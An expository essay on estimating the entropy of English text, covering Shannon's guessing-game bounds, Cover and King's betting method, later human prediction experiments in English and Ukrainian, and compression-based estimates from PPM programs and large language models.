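Shannon summarised the result as an entropy "of the order of one bit per letter" and a redundancy of "roughly 75%". The one bit is a round number close to 0.95, the midpoint of 0.6 and 1.3, and does not come from any single calculation.

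One bit per letter, the uncertainty of a fair coin toss, is an average. Most letters are nearly certain once the preceding 100 letters are known, and a minority, mainly at the beginnings of words, carry several bits each. The figure is also an estimate for 100 letters of context. Shannon expected the redundancy to be higher if the structure of paragraphs and chapters were included.

The round figures of one bit for the entropy and 75 per cent for the redundancy do not quite match. With 27 symbols, the maximum entropy is 4.76 bits, so an entropy of one bit means a redundancy of 79 per cent. The bounds of 0.6 and 1.3 bits correspond to redundancies of 87 and 73 per cent. A redundancy of 75 per cent would mean an entropy of 1.19 bits, near the top of the interval.

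The match is better for the alphabet without the space. Dividing by Shannon's conversion factor of 0.818 turns one bit per symbol into 1.22 bits per letter, which is a redundancy of 74 per cent against a maximum of 4.70 bits. His earlier estimate of 50 per cent was also for 26 letters, as 2.3 bits is about half of 4.70, so he may have had the smaller alphabet in mind for both. He did not specify which alphabet he meant, and the word "roughly" allows for the difference.

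### Why more guesses would not close the gap

The interval from 0.6 to 1.3 bits is wide, and a larger sample would not narrow it much, because sources with different entropies can produce the same guess counts. Suppose that only two letters are possible after any context. In one source, the likelier letter always has a probability of 75 per cent. In the other, half of the contexts determine the next letter and the other half make the two letters equally likely. An ideal predictor gets 75 per cent of letters on the first guess and the rest on the second from either source. Yet the first source has an entropy of 0.81 bits, the upper bound for these shares, and the second has an entropy of 0.5 bits, the lower bound.

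Savčuk (1964), in *On Estimates for the Entropy of a Language According to Shannon*, proved that the entropy can equal each bound under only one condition. It equals the lower bound only if, after every context, some letters are equally likely and the rest are impossible. It equals the upper bound only if the ranked probabilities are the same after every context, provided that no letter is ever certain. The two bounds coincide only for a source with the same number of equally likely letters after every context, like the rolls of a fair die. English is far from such a source, because the next letter is almost certain after a Q but could be any of many letters at the start of a word.

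With little or no context, frequency tables give the entropy directly, which shows where it falls between the bounds. Shannon's bounds for some of his columns were:

| Letters known | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 14 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper bound (bits) | 4.03 | 3.42 | 3.0 | 2.6 | 2.2 | 2.8 | 1.8 | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| Lower bound (bits) | 3.19 | 2.50 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.6 |

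With no letters known there is only one context, so the upper bound is exact and equals F₁, 4.03 bits. With one letter known, the entropy calculated from the tables of letter pairs is 3.32 bits, about nine tenths of the way from the lower bound to the upper. With two letters known, the tables of letter triples give 3.1 bits, slightly above the upper bound of 3.0. The true entropy cannot exceed the upper bound, so at least one of these two figures is inaccurate. Both are rough, because the bound comes from 100 trials and Shannon had to patch his table of triples.

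The true value probably moves down the interval as the context grows. Mahoney used a compression program as the guesser because it gives exact probabilities, so its average surprisal can be calculated and compared with the bounds from its rankings. On *Alice in Wonderland*, this surprisal was 86 per cent of the way from the lower bound to the upper with one letter of context, and 66 per cent with five. Mahoney suggested that a better predictor becomes nearly certain of some letters while others stay hard to predict, so its contexts differ more and the source is less like the case in which the upper bound is exact. These results make the middle of Shannon's interval more plausible than the top, but they don't determine a value for 100 letters.

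*Express Your Doubts* (2025) explains that guess counts can bound the entropy but not estimate it directly, because they leave out the guesser's confidence. Language models show how much that confidence can matter, since they produce both a ranking and the probabilities behind it. In *LLMZip* (2023), Valmeekam, Narayanan and colleagues used the model LLaMA-7B to recode Wikipedia text as a sequence of ranks, much as Shannon proposed. On their first batch of 100,000 tokens, compressing the ranks with zlib, a general-purpose program, took 1.05 bits per character, while a code built directly from the model's probabilities took 0.69. Part of the difference arises because zlib does not code the ranks as compactly as possible. With human guessers, experimenters can measure confidence by having them bet on the next letter and recording the size of each bet.

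### How far 100 trials can be trusted

Shannon's formulas use the share of letters a guesser would get on the first try, the second try and so on in an unlimited run of text, but he had to substitute counts from 100 trials. The small sample distorts the bounds in his table. He proved that neither bound can rise as the context grows, yet the upper bound rises from 2.2 bits with five letters known to 2.8 with six, then falls to 1.8 with seven. That one-bit drop is larger than the 0.7-bit gap between the upper and lower bounds for 100 letters.

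We can estimate a rough standard error for the hundred-letter upper bound from the counts. The surprisals of the guess numbers have a standard deviation of 1.9 bits, and dividing by the square root of the number of passages, 100, gives 0.19 bits. A second set of 100 passages, guessed equally well, could easily have produced an upper bound of 1.1 or 1.5 bits.

An entropy calculated from a small sample is also too low on average, because small samples miss rare outcomes that would add to the entropy. Basharin (1959), in *On a Statistical Estimate for the Entropy of a Sequence*, showed that entropies calculated from sample frequencies are biased but converge on the true value as the sample grows. The usual first correction adds (k − 1)/2n nats, where n is the number of trials and k the number of possible outcomes. For Shannon's unsmoothed upper bound, this adds 0.06 bits if only the nine guess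 numbers that turned up are possible, and 0.19 bits if all 27 are. The larger correction would raise the bound from 1.24 to 1.43 bits, which happens to match Mahoney's smoothed figure.

Ren, Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii (2019), in *Entropy Rate Estimation for English via a Large Cognitive Experiment*, measured both effects by drawing small samples from a much larger online version of the game. They took 1,000 random sets of 100 guessing sessions and, for each set, calculated the upper bound at every context length and extrapolated it to unlimited context. The mean result was 1.34 bits, and the middle 90 per cent ran from 1.12 to 1.47. With 1,000 sessions per set, the mean rose to 1.41 and the range narrowed to 1.38 to 1.44. They concluded that each context length needs about 1,000 predictions, ten times as many as Shannon had, and that his upper bound may be too low.

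*The Entropy of English Using PPM-Based Models* (Teahan and Cleary, 1996) quotes the speech-recognition researcher Frederick Jelinek, who objected that Shannon's text was "much too short" and that no text can ever be shown to represent English. The first objection can be met with a larger sample, but the second applies to every estimate of the entropy of English.

### What an imperfect guesser does to the lower bound

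Shannon's subject was skilled but not ideal, so the proof of the lower bound does not apply to these counts. Suppose each letter of a text is certain from the ones before it, so the entropy is zero, but a careless guesser finds the right letter on the first guess only half the time and on the second guess the other half. The shares are 0.5 and 0.5, and both formulas give one bit. The upper bound is still true, though useless, but the lower bound is too high by one bit.

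Guessing errors can never reduce either figure. Shannon proved that an ideal ranking puts at least as much of the text into its few most frequent numbers as any other reversible recoding that uses the same context. Any other ranking moves some of the probability from early guesses to later ones, and he showed that this raises the results of both formulas. The lower figure from a real person's counts is therefore at least as high as an ideal predictor's, and may be higher than the entropy. For this reason Thomas Cover and Roger King, who later developed the betting method, called it a "lower bound to an upper bound", as Teahan and Cleary report, and thought its meaning limited. Debowski (2018) likewise requires that human guesses be close to the optimal strategy if their counts are to be used in these formulas.

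Shannon had seen the problem and replied that the true entropy is normally well above the lower bound, because the possible next letters in English are rarely equally likely, and that this gap more than makes up for human error. He based this on "rough calculations" that he did not print. The gap can be large. When one letter is known, the entropy is 3.32 bits and the lower bound is 2.50, so a guesser's mistakes would have to raise the bound by more than 0.82 bits to make it false.

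No tables exist to measure the slack when 100 letters are known, but an example can show its rough size. Suppose an ideal predictor would have found on the first guess five of the seven letters that the subject found on the second. The bounds would drop from 0.64 and 1.33 bits to 0.54 and 1.11. If the true entropy were a third of the way up this range, it would be 0.73 bits, still above the 0.64 calculated from the subject's counts. Shannon's reply holds in this case, but it would fail if the subject had made many more such mistakes or if the entropy were closer to the bottom of the range. The subject's counts therefore do not rule out an entropy below 0.6 bits. The upper bound could be wrong only because of sampling error, since better guessing could only lower it.

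## Later experiments with people who guess or bet

Counting guesses doesn't record how confident the guesser is, and Shannon had only 100 trials at each context length. Thomas Cover and Roger King later had people bet on each letter, so that the size of the bet recorded their confidence. Other experimenters repeated Shannon's game with more people and more text.

### Turning winnings into bits

*A Convergent Gambling Estimate of the Entropy of English* (Cover and King, 1978) describes a method in which a bettor starts with one unit of capital and divides it among the 27 symbols that could come next. The bet on the symbol that occurs pays 27 for 1, and the bettor loses the other bets. The bettor then divides all of the new capital among the 27 symbols to bet on the next one. Holding money back would make no difference, because money spread evenly over all 27 symbols always returns the same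 amount.

Let b(xᵢ) be the fraction of capital that the bettor placed on the i-th letter of the text, having seen all the letters before it. After n letters, the capital is

Sₙ = 27ⁿ × b(x₁) × b(x₂) × … × b(xₙ)

Taking logarithms and dividing by n gives

(1/n) log₂ Sₙ = log₂ 27 − (1/n) Σ −log₂ b(xᵢ)

The last term is the bettor's average surprisal, if we read the bets as probabilities. Rearranging gives the estimate of the entropy:

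Ĥ = log₂ 27 − (1/n) log₂ Sₙ

If a bettor puts 10 per cent of the capital on T, then 50 per cent on H and 80 per cent on E, and those letters come up, the capital grows from 1 to 2.70, then to 36.45 and then to 787.32. The base-2 logarithm of the final capital is 9.62, or 3.21 per letter, and subtracting this from 4.75 leaves 1.55 bits per letter. The surprisals of the three letters are 3.32, 1 and 0.32 bits, which also average 1.55. If the bettor had put only 30 per cent on E, the capital would have ended at 295 and the estimate would have been 2.02 bits. E might still have been the bettor's first choice, in which case Shannon's method would have given the same guess number for both bets.

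The estimate is meaningful only if people's bets match the probabilities they believe. A bettor who wanted the largest expected win on a single letter would put everything on the favourite, and would go bankrupt at the first miss. Over a long text, the aim is to make the capital grow as fast as possible. The expected growth per letter is log₂ 27 minus the bettor's cross-entropy, so it is highest when the bets match the true probabilities. Kelly had already proved, in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (1956), that a gambler who receives tips over a communication channel and bets at fair odds can make capital grow at a maximum rate equal to the channel's rate of transmission.

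If English is ergodic, the estimate from a bettor who knows the true probabilities converges on the entropy as the text grows longer (Tune, 2013, *Information Theory*). Guess counts from the same ideal reader would converge only on an upper and a lower bound, with a gap between them. The previous section described two sources that produce identical guess counts although their entropies are 0.81 and 0.5 bits. A bettor would distinguish them, because half of the letters in the second source are certain and the bettor can stake all their capital on those letters. Real bettors don't know the true probabilities, so their results converge on their own cross-entropy, which is an upper bound on the entropy, and betting provides no lower bound.

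### Twelve bettors and 75 letters

Cover and King used *Jefferson the Virginian*, the same book Shannon had used. Twelve Stanford students and professors could read the book up to the test passage and then bet on the next 75 characters. Each spent about five hours at a computer terminal. Their bets gave entropy estimates from 1.29 to 1.90 bits per character, averaging 1.59. At 1.29 bits, a bettor's capital grows about elevenfold per letter.

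Combining the subjects' results gives two further estimates. One, 1.34 bits, uses their average winnings and depends almost entirely on the best bettor. The average of twelve subjects' winnings is at least a twelfth of the largest, so this estimate can exceed the best subject's by at most (log₂ 12)/75, or 0.05 bits. The best subject's estimate is 1.29 bits, and adding 0.05 gives 1.34.

Cover and King got the other figure, 1.25 bits, by combining the subjects' betting schemes in a weighted average, which did better than any single subject. Pooling helps when people are wrong about different letters. Suppose that one bettor puts 80 per cent on the correct letter at one position and 20 per cent at the next, and another does the reverse. Each alone needs an average of 1.32 bits per letter. The average of their bets puts 50 per cent on the correct letter both times, which needs 1 bit per letter.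 *On the entropy of the Malay language* (1981), a replication, also supported Cover's claim that a committee can bet better than individuals.

In a separate experiment, two subjects bet on 220 characters from *Contact: The First Four Minutes*, a psychology book by Leonard Zunin. Ren and colleagues give the subjects' results as 1.26 and 1.30 bits.

These numbers describe very little text, though they look consistent. All twelve subjects in the main experiment predicted the same 75 characters, so adding subjects did not average out the difficulty of the passage. If surprisals there varied as widely as those of the guess numbers in Shannon's hundred-letter test, the standard error from the choice of passage would be about 0.2 bits. The passage may also have been unusually hard for this book. A compression program that Teahan and Cleary trained on Malone's other volumes needed 1.73 bits per character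 on the passage and 1.49 on the whole last chapter.

The betting method also depends on people's ability to express their beliefs as numbers. *Experiments on predictability of word in context* notes that subjects can't be assumed to bet optimally, and Mahoney objected that betting is tedious and skews the probabilities. A bettor who always puts a tenth of their capital on letters that cannot occur adds 0.15 bits per letter to the estimate, however well they know English. When Ren and colleagues tried the betting game online, most subjects gave up before finishing because they had to set odds for 27 symbols every time, and the team went back to guessing.

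### More people and more samples

Later guessing experiments mostly gave figures above Shannon's upper bound of 1.3 bits. Ren and colleagues report that Jamison and Jamison (1968) tested two people on 50 and 40 phrases, with 100 characters of context, and obtained upper bounds of 1.63 and 1.67 bits. Moradi and colleagues obtained about 1.6 bits from one person reading a romance novel. When they gave eight people passages from four books, with 32 characters of context, the results ranged from 1.62 to 3.00 bits, a spread about twice the gap between Shannon's lower and upper bounds.

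Levitin and Reingold (1994), in *Entropy of Natural Languages*, applied a refined version of Shannon's method to printed Hebrew. They collected 1,000 independent samples, ten times as many as Shannon had at any one context length. Successive letters in one session share a topic and a guesser, so they provide less evidence than the same number of letters from separate passages.

They found the lower bound by linear programming, which finds the smallest value of a weighted sum when the weights must satisfy certain constraints. F_N is such a sum, since it adds the entropies in the separate contexts, weighted by how often each context occurs. The observed guess counts restrict the possible weights. If they are the only restriction and the guesser is ideal, the minimum is Shannon's own lower bound, which he reached by cutting the bars into slabs. Any further fact about the contexts adds a constraint,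 which can raise the minimum but not lower it.

### 172,954 predictions

Ren and colleagues ran by far the largest of the English experiments. They recruited 683 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and collected 172,954 predictions on 225 sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*. The sentences averaged 151 characters and used Shannon's 27 symbols. Subjects started at the beginning of a sentence and guessed each character until they got it right. They had only as many guesses as the sentence had characters, so anyone who made mistakes ran out before the end.

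With no context, fewer than 20 per cent of first guesses were right. The share rose to nearly 80 per cent at 100 characters, close to what Shannon's subject achieved. Part of the late rise probably occurred because the limit on guesses eliminated weaker players first. Over 85 per cent of subjects reached the 70th character, but the number fell quickly after that.

The upper bound calculated from all the sessions reached its lowest value, 1.407 bits, at the 70th character. To estimate the entropy rate, which requires unlimited context, Ren and colleagues fitted a curve to the bounds for the first 70 characters:

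f(n) = A n^(β−1) + h

Here n is the position of the character, h is the limit, and A and β set the height and steepness of the curve. The best fit had β = 0.484 and h = 1.393 bits. A second formula gave 1.353 bits for h. The team rejected a third, which gave 1.573 bits, because the limit cannot exceed an upper bound already measured.

The limit depends heavily on the shape of the curve. With β = 0.484, the excess over h falls only ninefold between the first character and the 70th. A curve that starts near 4 bits would still be about 0.3 bits above its limit there, but the measured bound was within 0.02 bits of that limit. Ren and colleagues noticed that the points for long contexts fell below the curve.

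Their published figure is lower still, about 1.22 bits, because they calculated it from the best sessions only. They took the sessions that reached at least the 70th character, ranked them by the average number of guesses per character, and fitted the curve again to the best 1,000. This selection lowered the estimate by nearly 0.2 bits. It is sound in principle, because entropy concerns the best possible prediction, and a distracted subject or one with poor English reveals little about that. But the ranking also favours easy sentences, lucky guesses and subjects who searched for the sentence online, which the team could not prevent.

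### How selection decides the Ukrainian figure

In *Entropy of Ukrainian*, Lavreniuk, Mudryi and Chaklosh (2026) adapted this design for volunteers and published enough detail to show the effect of selection. They recruited mainly through Telegram, and 184 people started at least one session. The text was 136 sentences from five articles in the newspaper *Ukrainska Pravda*. To keep people from quitting, the experimenters showed the first 70 characters of each sentence before asking for guesses. The alphabet had 34 symbols (33 letters and the space).

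The volunteers made 44,765 guesses to find 17,023 characters, an average of 2.6 guesses per character. Shannon's subject averaged 1.8 with the preceding 100 letters known. Motivation may explain some of the difference. The volunteers' chance of winning a prize draw rose with the number of sessions they completed, however carelessly they guessed.

Lavreniuk and colleagues first removed 30 sessions that were improbably good, since some participants admitted that they could look the sentences up. They then removed the weakest 65 per cent of the remaining sessions. The other 233 sessions, with 4,869 observations, gave an upper bound of 1.201 bits per character. Other cut-offs would have given very different results:

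| Weakest sessions removed | Sessions left | Upper bound (bits) | 95% interval (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 663 | 1.830 | 1.731–1.849 |
| 30% | 465 | 1.581 | 1.485–1.584 |
| 50% | 332 | 1.382 | 1.279–1.373 |
| 55% | 299 | 1.327 | 1.233–1.322 |
| 65% | 233 | 1.201 | 1.102–1.192 |
| 80% | 133 | 0.896 | 0.753–0.887 |
| 90% | 67 | 0.327 | 0.211–0.352 |

The bound falls from 1.83 to 0.33 without levelling off, so the data give no clear cut-off between careless players and good ones. Lavreniuk and colleagues said they chose 65 per cent because volunteers are less engaged than paid workers and because this cut-off has one of the narrowest confidence intervals. However, the 55 per cent cut-off has the narrowest interval, and its bound is 1.33.

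They also concluded that Ukrainian and English have similar entropies, 1.20 and 1.22 bits. By their account, Ren and colleagues had dropped the worst half of their English sessions. The same cut to the Ukrainian data would give 1.38 bits, and with no cut Ukrainian comes to 1.83 bits and English to 1.39. The agreement between the two languages therefore depends on having trimmed the Ukrainian data more heavily than the English.

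Luck alone can produce much of this decline. Suppose all the players were equally good and guessed 70 per cent of characters on the first try, in sessions of 25 characters, about the average length here. The best 35 per cent of sessions would then have a success rate of roughly 80 per cent, and the best tenth about 86 per cent. Removing the weak sessions would lower the estimate even though the players were equally good.

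The published confidence interval, 1.10 to 1.19 bits, lies entirely below the estimate it is supposed to surround, 1.201 bits, as it does at every cut-off from 40 to 80 per cent. Lavreniuk and colleagues obtained the interval by bootstrapping. They drew 2,000 new sets of sessions at random from the original ones, allowing repeats, and recalculated the bound for each set. A set with repeats contains fewer distinct sessions than the original, so the downward bias of small samples is stronger in it. The median of the 2,000 results was 1.149 bits, 0.05 below the estimate.

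The estimate itself probably has the same bias. Lavreniuk and colleagues calculated the bound separately at each position from 70 to 110 and averaged the results, so each position had about 120 observations, hardly more than Shannon had. If the original sample understates the entropy by as much as the resampled sets do, the corrected bound would be about 1.25 bits. Neither this correction nor the interval accounts for the choice of cut-off, which affects the estimate far more.

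### A weaker lower bound

Lavreniuk and colleagues also report a lower bound of 0.599 bits and attribute its formula to Shannon. The formula they print is Σ qᵢ log₂ i, where qᵢ is again the share of characters found on the i-th guess, but Shannon's is Σ i(qᵢ − qᵢ₊₁) log₂ i. Collecting the terms in Shannon's sum shows that each character found on the second guess contributes 2 bits, compared with 1 bit in the printed formula. Each character found on the third guess contributes 2.75 bits in Shannon's formula and 1.58 bits in the printed one.

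The printed formula is still a valid lower bound for an ideal guesser. The i-th most probable letter in a context has a probability of at most 1/i, so its surprisal is at least log₂ i. But the bound is looser than Shannon's. For the smoothed counts from his hundred-letter test, it gives 0.40 bits, while his formula gives 0.64.

If Lavreniuk and colleagues calculated their result of 0.599 bits with the formula they printed, Shannon's formula would give a higher value. If the increase were proportional to the one for Shannon's counts, the result would be about 0.96 bits. The difference affects how they interpret language models' scores on the same news.

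### People and language models on the same text

Nine language models, all scored before any training to follow instructions, predicted the Ukrainian sentences from the 70th character onwards. Four versions of Google's Gemma 3 improved steadily with size:

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Bits per character |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 1 | 0.980 |
| Gemma 3 | 4 | 0.831 |
| Gemma 3 | 12 | 0.757 |
| Gemma 3 | 27 | 0.717 |

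Every model scored better than the human upper bound of 1.201, including Llama 3.1, which does not officially support Ukrainian and scored 0.942. Because several models came close to the human lower bound of 0.599, Lavreniuk and colleagues suspected that the models had overfitted to news, fitting its habits too closely to represent the language as a whole. They may be right about news, but the lower bound is poor evidence for it, because people are not ideal guessers and a better predictor can score below a bound computed from their guesses. With Shannon's formula, most of the models might well have scored below the lower bound. The articles appeared after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorised them.

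Two flaws in the comparison affect the size of the gap between humans and models. The models' text included capitals and punctuation, which the human version left out. The human figure comes from guess counts, which don't measure how confident people were, while the models' scores use their full probabilities. A fairer test would rank each model's predictions and apply Shannon's formula to the ranks. That would raise the models' figures, as happened when LLaMA-7B's ranks replaced its probabilities in the compression test described earlier.

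In an earlier comparison, *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022), people predicted tokens. An estimate then in circulation put human perplexity at about 12 per word, compared with 20.5 for GPT-3. Shlegeris and colleagues traced the human figure to a study in which people only rated sentences as human or inhuman. The researchers in that study had fitted a curve to the ratings of weak models and extended it far beyond the data.

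Shlegeris and colleagues asked sixty people to guess the next token of ordinary web pages, with one guess each time. Over 18,530 guesses, they were right 29 per cent of the time, while GPT-3 was right 56 per cent of the time on the same collection. GPT-Neo-125M, which has about a thousandth of GPT-3's parameters, also beat every participant. Practice did not help much, since the seven people who guessed more than 500 tokens each, over roughly five hours, scored between 26 and 32 per cent.

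Some of this gap arises because people had to predict tokens and have no experience of how software splits words into them. When Shlegeris and colleagues counted only tokens that were whole words, the gap narrowed considerably, but this filter also removed many rare names, which models predict better than people do.

A single guess again does not show how confident a reader is, and no one can state probabilities for 50,000 tokens. So in a second experiment, 54 people compared two tokens at a time, the true one and one sampled from the small model GPT-2, and stated how likely each was to be the real continuation. Each comparison gives a ratio between the two tokens' probabilities, and enough of these ratios determine the reader's probability for the true token. Suppose a reader thinks the true token is twice as likely as one alternative and four times as likely as the only other. Relative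 to the true token, the three probabilities are 1, 1/2 and 1/4, which add up to 1.75, so the true token's probability is 1/1.75, or 57 per cent. Shlegeris and colleagues estimated the full sum from the sampled tokens. They divided each ratio by GPT-2's probability for the sampled token, because tokens to which GPT-2 gives a high probability appear more often in the sample.

By this measure, too, people did worse than the smallest released version of GPT-2, which has 117 million parameters. Using few alternatives makes any predictor look better than it is, by up to half a bit in the team's tests. Other features of the method made participants look worse than they were: they could choose from only 11 preset levels of confidence, and some found the scoring hard to understand. The team accepted that poor calibration, a mismatch between stated confidence and actual success, probably explains part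 of the human result.

*The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) adds that models may beat people at prediction because they store more general knowledge, and that models that do so may still plan poorly. Shlegeris and colleagues also distinguished predicting text from writing it. A writer needs only one reasonable continuation, but a predictor must weigh every plausible one, including names and facts that no single person would know.

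### What the guesser adds to the number

A bettor's score is the entropy of the text plus a penalty for the bettor's wrong probabilities, and the score alone doesn't reveal how large each part is. Boredom, fatigue and unfamiliar tokens all increase the penalty, which makes the upper bound looser but still valid. Cheating and selecting sessions by their results can push the score below the entropy, so that it is no longer an upper bound. Someone who has looked up the sentence is no longer predicting it, and an experimenter who keeps the luckiest sessions is using the answers to choose the predictor. The Ukrainian result of 1.83 bits is therefore a loose upper bound, but the 0.33-bit result can't be treated as an upper bound.

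Experimenters could select skilled guessers using one set of sentences and score them on another, so that luck in the first round would not inflate the final scores. Lavreniuk and colleagues recommend paying participants for accuracy and using unpublished sentences, which people cannot look up. They suggest at least 500 participants and 100,000 observations. Such an experiment would reliably measure how well skilled readers predict, but it would probably not give the tightest bound on the entropy of the text, because even small language models have outscored the people tested so far.

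## Compressors and language models as the guesser

A program that predicts text gives a probability for every symbol that could come next, so experimenters don't have to infer its confidence from guess counts or bets, and they can score it on millions of characters. Its average surprisal is an upper bound on the entropy of the text, as a bettor's is. In *An Estimate of an Upper Bound for the Entropy of English*, Brown, Della Pietra and colleagues (1992) stressed that researchers must build the model without knowledge of the test text. Otherwise they could give that exact text a probability of one and score zero bits. Even allowing only the characters that occur in the test sample would have lowered the team's score noticeably, and the score would no longer have been an upper bound.

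### Turning probabilities into a file

Arithmetic coding compresses a text into a file whose length is almost exactly the text's total surprisal. Jorma Rissanen and Richard Pasco developed the method in the 1970s. It represents a whole message as one number between 0 and 1. The program divides the line from 0 to 1 into one segment for each possible first symbol, making each segment as long as its symbol's probability. It keeps the segment for the symbol that occurred, divides that segment in the same way for the second symbol, and continues to the end of the message.

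In the betting example, the probabilities for the word THE were 10 per cent for T, 50 per cent for H after T, and 80 per cent for E after TH. If the symbols are in alphabetical order along the line, those before T have a total probability of 0.80. After T, those before H have a total of 0.20, and after TH, those before E have a total of 0.10.

| Letter | Probability | Part of the current segment | Segment that remains |
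|---|---|---|---|
| T | 0.10 | 0.80 to 0.90 | 0.80 to 0.90 |
| H | 0.50 | 0.20 to 0.70 | 0.82 to 0.87 |
| E | 0.80 | 0.10 to 0.90 | 0.825 to 0.865 |

The last segment is 0.04 wide, the product of the three probabilities. The sender needs enough binary digits to identify a number inside it. Every number that begins 0.110101 in binary lies between 0.828 and 0.844, so the six digits 110101 are enough, and no shorter string would do. The total surprisal of the three letters is 4.64 bits. Arithmetic coding needs less than two bits more than the total surprisal, however long the message is, so the excess is negligible for a book.

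The receiver runs the same program and divides the line in the same way. The number 0.828 falls in the segment for T. Given T, the program divides that segment again, and the number falls in the part for H. The program then divides that part, and the number falls in the part for E. The receiver also needs the length of the message or a symbol that marks its end.

This is Shannon's twin scheme with probabilities in place of guesses. The sender transmits a position on a line instead of the rank of each letter. Both programs must divide the line identically, just as the twins must make the same guesses.

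Coding the message as a whole also avoids the waste of rounding each codeword up to a whole number of bits. Valmeekam and colleagues measured this waste using LLaMA-7B's predictions. Their sample of Wikipedia took 0.845 bits per character with a separate, rounded code for each token, and 0.710 with arithmetic coding.

A compressor can also be used as a predictor. In *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023), Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues turned gzip, a common file compressor, into a predictor by checking how much each possible next symbol would lengthen the compressed file. A symbol that adds three bits has an implied probability of 1/8. Any program that compresses text and restores it exactly therefore gives a bound on the entropy, even if it never calculates a probability.

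### From word counts to neural networks

Brown and colleagues at IBM collected 583 million words of news, encyclopedias, legal depositions, parliamentary proceedings and office correspondence. Their trigram model predicts each word from the two words before it. Many three-word sequences never occur even in a collection that large, so the model also uses the frequencies for shorter contexts. The team fitted the weights for each context length on text they had left out of the counts.

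They tested the model on the Brown Corpus, a standard collection of 500 prose samples first printed in 1961, with 5.96 million characters in total. The model had to predict capitals, digits and punctuation as well as letters. It needed 1.75 bits per character, of which 1.61 were for predicting the words, 0.08 for spelling words outside its vocabulary, 0.04 for capitals and 0.02 for spacing. A code based on the frequencies of single characters needed 4.46 bits per character, and the standard Unix compression program needed 4.43.

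The team called the trigram idea "almost moronic" from a linguist's point of view, because it captures which words occur next to each other but not meaning or the structure of a whole sentence. They thought people probably predict English better than a trigram model does.

Teahan and Cleary used prediction by partial matching (PPM), a compression method that counts characters instead of words. The program records which characters have followed each short context so far. To predict the character after "thei", it combines the counts for what has followed "thei", "hei", "ei" and shorter strings. The counts are empty at the start, so early predictions are poor. On the last chapter of *Jefferson the Virginian*, the program needed 2.40 bits per character when it started from nothing, and 1.60 after training on the rest of the book and Malone's five later volumes on Jefferson. Replacing common letter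 pairs such as TH with single symbols lowered this to 1.49, and adding Jefferson's own writings to the training text lowered it to 1.46.

The trained program scored 1.73 bits on Cover and King's passage, within the range of their human bettors' scores. The bettors could follow the story and use what they knew about Jefferson, while the program only had counts of what follows short strings. Predictors that work very differently can thus get similar scores, so a score alone does not show how a predictor reached it.

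Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii (2018), in *Cross Entropy of Neural Language Models at Infinity*, achieved a large improvement with a recurrent neural network, which processes text one character at a time and keeps a running summary of what came before. Teahan and Cleary had thought large further improvements might be difficult. On English news from the web, the network needed 1.21 bits per character, compared with 1.44 for a PPM program and 1.45 for a model based on counts of character strings. All three predicted the same collection of text, so the gain came from the predictor.

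Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii extrapolated their best-known figure, 1.12 bits, rather than measuring it. They fitted a curve to the scores for different amounts of training data and context, then calculated where it would level off if both were unlimited. They warned that the result was sensitive to the range of data they used. When they extrapolated only the amount of training data, the limits were 1.14 bits for the network, 1.21 for the string counts and 1.30 for PPM. The three limits would be the same if they were the entropy of the news text. They differ because each reflects what one kind of model could achieve, so the firm result is the measured 1.21 bits.

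Large language models then brought the scores below one bit per character. LLaMA-7B scored 0.71 bits on a Wikipedia sample that Valmeekam and colleagues had reduced to Shannon's 27 symbols. The model's training data apparently included Wikipedia, so they also tested it on *Legends of Texas*, a book that Project Gutenberg put online after the model's release, and the score rose to 0.84 bits. The training data may still have included some of this text, because the book dates from 1924 and other copies or extracts may have been online earlier.

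Delétang and colleagues used Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, to compress a billion bytes of Wikipedia, including its formatting code. The model reduced the data to 8.3 per cent of its original size, or 0.66 bits per byte, compared with 2.58 for gzip. Chinchilla's training data included Wikipedia, but memory of the test data probably doesn't explain why the model, trained mainly on text, also compressed small patches of photographs better than the image format PNG did. Delétang and colleagues attribute that result to in-context learning, in which a model adjusts its predictions to patterns earlier in the same input while its parameters stay fixed.

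### Text that is newer than the model

The most reliable way to rule out memorised text is to test a model on text written after its training ended. Greene (2026), in *Compression and Intelligence*, did this by testing the Qwen3 models on two texts that appeared about a year after the models' release. The first is one megabyte of English news articles from 2026, and the second is Pope Leo XIV's encyclical *Magnifica humanitas*, published in May 2026. Greene also used an old text, James Joyce's novel *Finnegans Wake*, for its dense invented language.

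| Compressor | 2026 news (bits per byte) | 2026 encyclical | *Finnegans Wake* |
|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 3.03 | 2.74 | 3.68 |
| zstd | 2.47 | 2.38 | 3.25 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.80 | 0.71 | 2.11 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.66 | 0.61 | 1.96 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.60 | 0.56 | 1.87 |

The number in each model's name is its parameter count in billions. The largest model's 0.60 bits is a sound upper bound on the entropy of this sample of news, unless the articles repeat older text at length. The model also had to predict capitals and punctuation, yet its figure equals the lower end of Shannon's interval, which is not a firm lower limit.

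Newer models give similar or slightly lower figures. Uncheatable Eval's *LLM Compression Leaderboard (Base Model)* scores base models on newly collected text, to avoid testing them on text they have memorised. In November 2026 the model with the best average was Google's gemma-4-31B, at 0.60 bits per byte on BBC news, 0.55 on English Wikipedia and 0.73 on fan fiction. The safeguard works only if the text is newer than the model. This is hardest to guarantee for the latest entries, one of which has the date 31 October 2026 in its name. The largest model on the list has 49 billion parameters, and the strongest commercial models are absent, so lower figures are probably already possible.

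### Why the scores are hard to compare

Since 1992, the best scores have fallen from 1.75 bits per character to about 0.6. Some of the drop comes from changes in the test text and the scoring method.

| Predictor | Test text | Symbols | Score (bits) | Could the test text have been in training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word trigrams, 1992 | Brown Corpus | 95 characters | 1.75 | No |
| PPM, 1996 | Chapter on Jefferson | 27 symbols | 1.46 | No |
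| Recurrent network, 2018 | Web news | 139 characters | 1.21 | No |
| LLaMA-7B, 2023 | Wikipedia | 27 symbols | 0.71 | Probably |
| LLaMA-7B, 2023 | *Legends of Texas* | 27 symbols | 0.84 | Possibly |
| Chinchilla 70B, 2023 | Wikipedia with formatting | Bytes | 0.66 | Probably |
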